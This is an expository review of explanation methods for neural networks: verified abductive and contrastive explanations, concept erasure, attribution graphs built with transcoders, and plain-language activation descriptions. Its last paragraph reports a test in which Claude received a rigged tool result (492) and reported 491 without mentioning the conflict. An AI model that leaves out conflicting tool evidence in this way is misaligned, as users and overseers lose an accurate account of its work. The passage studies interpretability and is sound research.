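Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with a tiny network. Given the input (0, 1, 1), it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether the last two features guarantee class 2, a program called a verifier fixes them at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. It passes these ranges through the layers and computes that class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two features are sufficient. To find a minimal set, the search starts with all the features fixed and tries to free each one in turn.

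This becomes very slow for large networks. When the ranges are too wide to settle a question, the verifier splits it into cases according to whether each ReLU is active, and the number of cases can double with every ReLU. The search also needs one proof per pixel, or 784 for a small image of a digit.

Verifiers therefore work with a time limit. If time runs out on a pixel, the standard method has to keep it in the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), the resulting explanation for a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs covers much of the image. The paper separates the unresolved pixels from those known to matter, which makes the explanation easier to read. The guarantee still covers only limited changes to each pixel's value.

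A faster verifier would still return a set of pixels, which doesn't tell a reader what the network detected there. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* and move the guarantee from pixels to learned prototypes. In their example, a network labels a bird "royal penguin", and the explanation is its best match, a royal penguin's beak. But another image could have the same best match and still score higher for "emperor penguin" (137) than for "royal penguin" (115). Their method adds information about other matches until no such image is possible. It needs no verifier, but it only works for networks built on prototypes.

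### Keeping and erasing concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, extend the two definitions to named concepts in ordinary image classifiers. They test a set of concepts in four steps:

1. Put each concept's name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour", and average the numbers that CLIP computes for them. The average is the concept vector.
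2. Convert the network's activations h(x) into CLIP's numbers with a learned linear map.
3. Erase the chosen concepts there.
4. Convert the result back with a second linear map and run the head g on it.

Suppose a model predicts "ship" if it detects either a harbour or both water and a mast, and a photograph contains all three.

| Concepts kept | Concepts erased | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, water, mast | None | Ship |
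| Harbour, water | Mast | Ship |
| Harbour, mast | Water | Ship |
| Water, mast | Harbour | Ship |
| Harbour | Water, mast | Ship |
| Water | Harbour, mast | Not ship |
| Mast | Harbour, water | Not ship |
| None | Harbour, water, mast | Not ship |

The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {water, mast}, and the contrastive ones are {harbour, water} and {harbour, mast}. Erasing any single concept leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tests concepts one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

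Each family determines the other. One set "hits" another if they share a member. {Harbour} hits both contrastive sets. {Water, mast} does too, because it shares water with one and mast with the other, but water alone would miss {harbour, mast}. Conversely, {harbour, water} and {harbour, mast} are the minimal sets that hit both {harbour} and {water, mast}. A set that guarantees the answer must keep at least one member of every contrastive set, because otherwise all the members of some contrastive set could be erased and the answer could change.

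Ignatiev and colleagues proved this relation for input features, using a result from the 1980s about diagnosing faults. An example in their paper omits one of the explanations that the relation gives. In the example, a user skips anything long and any follow-up by an unknown author. For a short, new item by a known author, they give {short, new} as the only abductive explanation. But there are two minimal ways to make the user skip the item: change its length, or change both its novelty and its author. The set {short, known author} also contains a feature from each of these changes, so it too guarantees that the user will read the item.

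It also follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

### The monotonicity assumption

Proving that two concepts out of 300 guarantee a prediction would normally require testing all 2²⁹⁸ combinations of the other 298. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if erasing some concepts doesn't change the prediction, restoring any of them won't change it either. They then only need to erase all 298 concepts together and run the head once.

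The assumption can fail. Suppose the photograph also contains a road, and the model predicts "truck" when it detects a harbour and a road but no water. With only the harbour kept, the model predicts "ship", so {harbour} passes the single check. Restoring only the road changes the prediction to "truck", so {harbour} does not guarantee "ship".

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on groups of images that a model had treated alike, such as images of cars it had labelled correctly. For each group, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images, chose five images for each explanation, and restored ten random concepts one by one. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these checks, depending on the group. Canizales and colleagues take this as support for a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

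That seems generous, because the rate was below 75% in four of the eight groups with results. A set that fails even one check doesn't guarantee the prediction, so in the worst group, at least 47% of the tested explanation-image pairs were not abductive explanations in the strict sense.

Contrastive explanations are better supported, because running the head once with the set erased shows directly that the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues also prove that the minimal contrastive sets are the same with or without the monotonicity assumption. But their proof considers every smaller set, while two of their search algorithms remove only one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, these algorithms can stop before reaching a minimal set.

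### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues' method, Ortho, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the scores of all other listed concepts unchanged. Suppose the activations are (1, 1), the vector for "harbour" is (1, 0) and the vector for "water" is (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 1 for harbour and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for water. Erasing harbour by setting only the first activation to zero would lower the water score to 0.8. Ortho changes the activations to (0, 1.75) instead, which keeps the water score at 1.4. But if (0, 1) is the vector for "fog" and fog isn't on the list, the fog score rises from 1 to 1.75.

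To erase concepts, SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the ones to be erased. The sum also loses anything the concepts can't express, so the prediction can change before any concept is erased. This happened so often with the network VGG19 that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SPLiCE on it.

LEACE, the erasure method tested on LIBERTy's texts, learns from labelled examples. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (*LEACE*, 2023) designed it so that no linear classifier can detect the concept after erasure. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover it (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026), but that matters less when the head is a single linear layer, which can't use such information.

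### Three ways to search

NaiveEnum tries sets in order of size, and Canizales and colleagues stopped it at two concepts.

XpEnum uses the hitting-set relation. On the ship example, it might begin by keeping nothing. The answer changes, so it shrinks the erased set to a contrastive explanation, such as {harbour, water}. It then keeps only {harbour}, which hits that set. The answer is "ship", so {harbour} is an abductive explanation. Next it keeps only {water}, but the answer changes, which reveals a second contrastive explanation, {harbour, mast}. Only {water, mast} now hits both contrastive sets without including the harbour. Keeping it preserves the answer, so it is also an abductive explanation. No candidates remain, so the search is complete. Finding the smallest hitting sets is hard, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) report in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive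 Systems* that modern solvers can handle it in practice.

XpSatEnum collects the explanations found for any image in a group and tries each one on all the other images, so it finds more of the explanations that the images share.

With Ortho or SPLiCE, XpEnum processed 700 images in 5 to 10 minutes, while NaiveEnum took 1.5 to 2 hours. XpSatEnum averaged five hours with Ortho and two with SPLiCE. LEACE needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts, so XpEnum with LEACE often reached its ten-hour limit before finding any abductive explanations.

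### A few explanations for many images

The experiments used CLIP itself and two older networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, as classifiers. The images came from RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. The searches found up to thousands of explanations per image, but a few explanations applied to many images. In each of the four groups that Canizales and colleagues discuss most, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image, and the other methods usually needed no more than ten.

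These figures include only images whose prediction changed when Canizales and colleagues erased the whole list of concepts. For CLIP on RIVAL-10, they chose a list of 150 concepts that, when erased together, changed the prediction for at least three quarters of the images.

An explanation can also cover many images without being meaningful. For cars in ResNet18, keeping only the concept "taxi" preserved the label in 86% of images, which makes sense. For satellite pictures of crop fields in VGG19, keeping only "modest" preserved the label in 96% of images, only "memorial" in 90%, and only "jacket" in 88%. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's less plausible explanations may come from a poor linear map to CLIP rather than from the network's reasoning, in which case the concept names would be wrong even though the head's outputs are right.

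For misclassified images, a contrastive explanation lists concepts whose erasure removes the wrong label. Canizales and colleagues call these "repairs". The table shows the single concepts that most often removed the wrong label when erased with LEACE.

| Mistake | Model | Erased concept and share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Truck given another label | ResNet18 | Civic 75%, taxi 70%, van 65% |
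| Horse labelled "car" | CLIP | Taxi 100%, driver 100% |
| Deer labelled "car" | VGG19 | Traffic, parking, van and bus, each 100% |
| Lake labelled "pasture" | VGG19 | Sea, ocean, smoke, comet and dust, each 100% |

The first three rows suggest plausible reasons for the mistakes, though the groups of misclassified images were small, usually under 100. But the percentages count every changed label, whether or not the new label was correct. For the lakes, erasing "sea" removed the label "pasture", but removing evidence of water is unlikely to make a network recognise a lake. Each change also affects only one image's activations and leaves the network itself unchanged, so it would make the same mistake again.

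### Whether the explanations are causal

Canizales and colleagues call their explanations causal because they change the activations and observe the head's output. As with edits made by a generator, such a change supports a causal claim about a named concept only if the erasure removes that concept and nothing else.

Their own checks raise doubts about whether the erasure works. They trained a separate linear classifier to measure "wheels" in a network's activations. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and converted the result back, the measured strength fell only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84. The conversion may explain part of both drops, but most of the erased concept remained. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports a related problem in image generators, where erasing one concept noticeably degrades others, especially when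 their vectors overlap. The activations left after erasure may also be unlike those of any real image, which is a common objection to deletion tests.

The fixed list of concepts further limits the claim. Canizales and colleagues start from about 13,000 common words in captions of everyday photographs and cut them to between 150 and 300 for each model. As with CE-FAM, an explanation can't name a watermark that isn't on the list. With Ortho, the watermark can also remain in the activations throughout, because 300 concept vectors span at most 300 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. "Harbour is sufficient" then means that the harbour is sufficient together with everything the list leaves out.

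Most importantly, the tests concern the head and the mapped concept vectors, not the photograph. Canizales and colleagues took the concepts in some contrastive explanations, such as the sea and the freight around a ship, and used an image generator to remove them from the pictures. If the explanations described the effect of removing these things from the scene, the labels should have changed, but the network still gave the correct label for 96% of the edited images.

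Canizales and colleagues found that the removed concepts were still present in the activations of the edited images, and they conclude that the network may infer the sea from its context. Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly represent "ship", since the two so often appear together. The researchers excluded concepts whose vectors were too similar to a class, but considerable overlap can remain at a cosine similarity of 0.9, their cut-off for near-duplicate concepts. Erasing "sea" could then change the label by erasing part of the representation of "ship". The coloured bars produced misleading TCAV results in much the same way. Measuring how much the label changes when the vector for "ship" is held fixed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

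## Attribution graphs that link input tokens to concepts

Canizales and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts and erased them at a single layer. Researchers at Anthropic avoid both restrictions with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model got from one prompt to one output. It links the prompt's tokens (words and pieces of words) to concepts found in the model's layers, and links those concepts to the next token the model predicts.

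### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The layers of a language model have two main components, attention and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP then processes the information at each position with a set of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

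A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. It is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations accurately using only a few of its many dictionary units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will then stand for one concept.

An autoencoder only copies its input, so it can show what a layer represents but not what the layer computes. A transcoder has a similar form, but as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it imitates the MLP by learning to predict its output from its input. A transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. With x as the input at a layer and W_enc and W_dec as learned weights, the unit activations a and the predicted MLP output ŷ are

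a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = sum of W_dec a over this layer and all earlier layers

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y is the real MLP output and wᵢ is the vector that unit i writes. The first term measures the prediction error. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active units, and λ sets how heavily they count. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

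Researchers name the units after training by reading the texts in which each unit is most active and checking which tokens it makes more likely. A unit that responds to the word "digital" is easy to name, and so is a unit in a late layer that promotes the token "Austin", which they label "say Austin". Units in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which a language model writes the names, since people can't inspect millions of units.

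The names given to units can be wrong even when people write them. Ameisen and colleagues could check each unit on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, which isn't possible with ordinary language. They found that they had misread one unit. From example texts, they had thought it detected sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### A replacement model for one prompt

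A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

To explain a single prompt, the method corrects the replacement model in two ways. It adds error nodes that supply the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the MLP's actual output. It also fixes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their values from the original model's run. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

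The corrections also make the effect of one unit on another a simple product:

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source unit, and w(s → t) is the combined strength of all direct routes from the source to the target. The edges into an active unit add up to its activation.

In an invented example, the score for "Austin" is 10. A "Texas" unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 6, a "say a capital" unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 contributes 3, and an error node contributes 1. The Texas unit gets 3.2 of its activation from the token "Dallas" and 0.8 from an error node. The "say a capital" unit gets 2.7 from the token "capital" and 0.3 from an error node. Passing each unit's contribution back in these proportions gives this table:

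| | Through "Texas" | Through "say a capital" | Direct | Token or error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| "capital" | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Error nodes | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Unit score | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The edges from tokens to units are feature attributions for a concept, because they show which words activated "Texas". The edges from units to the output are a concept explanation, because they show how much "Texas" contributed to "Austin". Concept Relevance Propagation produces similar attributions for the channels of one layer. An attribution graph has units in every layer, so it also has edges between concepts, which can show intermediate steps of the computation.

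In the example, the tokens account for 75% of the score and the error nodes for 25%. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. They calculate it from the edges' absolute values or from positive edges only, because edges in real graphs can be negative and would otherwise cancel positive ones. In one of their graphs, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

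Cross-layer units also shorten the paths, which makes a graph easier to read but can hide part of the computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen units. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into units in the first layer. If the original model strengthens the concept layer by layer, the shorter graph is unfaithful on that point.

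### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, Dallas units activated Texas units, and "capital" units activated "say a capital" units. The Texas and "say a capital" units both promoted "say Austin" units and the output "Austin" itself. The Dallas units also had direct positive edges to "Austin". A heatmap over the words could have marked "Dallas" and "capital" as important without showing whether the Texas units contributed to the answer.

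The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. After naming and grouping the units, they set one group's activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected the "say a capital" units, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" units, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They also activated the California units from a version of the prompt about Oakland in place of the Texas units, and the model answered "Sacramento".

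A test on addition gave less consistent results. For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units that represent a first number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the units that represent a second number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92.

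These interventions are better evidence than the graph alone, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of units, and typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on units within that range. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

Broader tests gave mixed results. The graph's measure of one unit's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for direct steps than for long chains.

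### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one test, a user wrote to Claude in scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

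A graph also shows only active units, although it can matter that a unit is inactive. Claude has "can't answer" units that are active by default, and units for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst needs to include the "can't answer" units, which are inactive on that prompt. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented person can reveal them.

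A full graph can have millions of edges, which is too many to read, so the researchers also remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a score of 0.87. With the default setting, 55 nodes remained and the score was 0.70.

### Grouping and naming the units

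Even 55 nodes are too many to follow at once, and several often stand for nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no unit active on all of them. Each "say during" unit covered only some contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised units. Researchers therefore merge related units into groups by hand. For example, one unit in the Texas group responds to texts about Texan law, but only its connection with Texas matters for the Dallas prompt.

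*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Interpreting a graph takes a trained person one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, and tests can take longer. Grouping the features is also subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

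Anthropic released tools for making these graphs for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and other researchers have since automated much of the grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the unit descriptions to GPT-5 mini and asked it to group and name them. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, another language model used the group descriptions to pick out matching texts. It did about equally well with human groups (81.8%) and automatic ones (81.7% when the pipeline grouped the 50 most influential units).

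The pipeline also found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. But the researchers chose a task whose intermediate step was already well known. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline also ignores the graph's edges, so it could merge units with similar names but different effects.

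*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons that are activated by the same input tokens and raise or lower the same outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The automatic descriptions of what activates each group scored about as well as an expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and the descriptions of its effects on the output scored better (0.812 against 0.648). However, the automatic descriptions were the best of 20 for each group, and language models did the scoring.

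### Simple baselines and single neurons

Grouping units well helps little if the units themselves are poor. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering models towards a concept and at detecting concepts in text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which autoencoders did no better than logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

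Many such baselines need labelled examples of a concept already chosen. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that finding the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. That is a good reason to use dictionaries for exploration, but not for detecting a concept that one can already label.

Single neurons are a more direct challenge because they need neither labels nor a trained dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that earlier comparisons with autoencoders used the MLP's outputs, which required about 100 times as many components to explain a behavior as the activations of its neurons did. When they also replaced Integrated Gradients with a method based on layer-wise relevance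 propagation, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to match verbs to their subjects. They found small groups of neurons that link cities to states, as in the Dallas graph.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If a unit represents something the model uses, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They counted a unit as recurring if the other transcoder had a unit that read and wrote in nearly the same directions. They used the same comparison to check whether each unit matched a single neuron.

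| Units in the transcoder | Recurring units | Recurring units that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 2% of the units in the largest transcoder recurred, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. The units that matched neurons were also the most faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input, and found a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The units that matched neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while the other units scored 0.05.

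Transcoders did better than neurons on specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and almost never for neurons. Yet the neurons' detection scores averaged 0.988 out of 1, so a high score doesn't prove that a unit stands for the concept. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons with mixed meanings, while the transcoder combined neurons into clearer "red" units.

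These results come mainly from single-layer transcoders in open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Tests on cross-layer transcoders were only preliminary, so the results may not fully apply to Anthropic's graphs.

The choice of transcoder can also determine whether an intervention seems to work. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the line that ends with that word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the steering test on open models. With one family of transcoders, the word the researchers tried to induce reached a probability of 0.48 to 0.85, but with another it never exceeded 0.000005. The size of the effect depended on the transcoder rather than the model. An intervention may therefore fail because the transcoder is poor, even if the model does plan.

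Newer ways of dividing up a model may reduce the need for transcoders. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that its method, VPD, gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than single-layer or cross-layer transcoders. Part of the advantage may come from training VPD on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

### What frozen attention hides

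Fixing the attention patterns makes the sums exact, but the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this output comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because the word follows an earlier "Aunt".

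The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct. Interventions don't show this either, because the researchers keep attention fixed in those too. Arora and colleagues also treat attention patterns as constants in their neuron graphs.

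*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that cause attention and labels them automatically. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, its graph shows which properties of "containing" and "Dallas" lead the model to connect the two words. It also shows a later attention head moving "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Anthropic's original graphs lack this kind of edge.

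### Describing activations in plain language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents another recent approach, which doesn't use a fixed dictionary. Two language models are trained together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Descriptions are rewarded according to how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and people can read them without first naming or grouping any units.

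The researchers tested the descriptions on the rabbit poem with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than Haiku 3.5. They replaced mentions of rabbits with mice in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Descriptions also often contain false details. One wrongly stated that a text on Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Training did not make such errors less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

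Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have similar problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that their answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Oracle Lens, a method that writes free-text descriptions and can also convert them back into directions.

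A description of one activation doesn't show which words produced it or how it affected the output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use attribution graphs. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that units for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question and outweighed a unit for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result.
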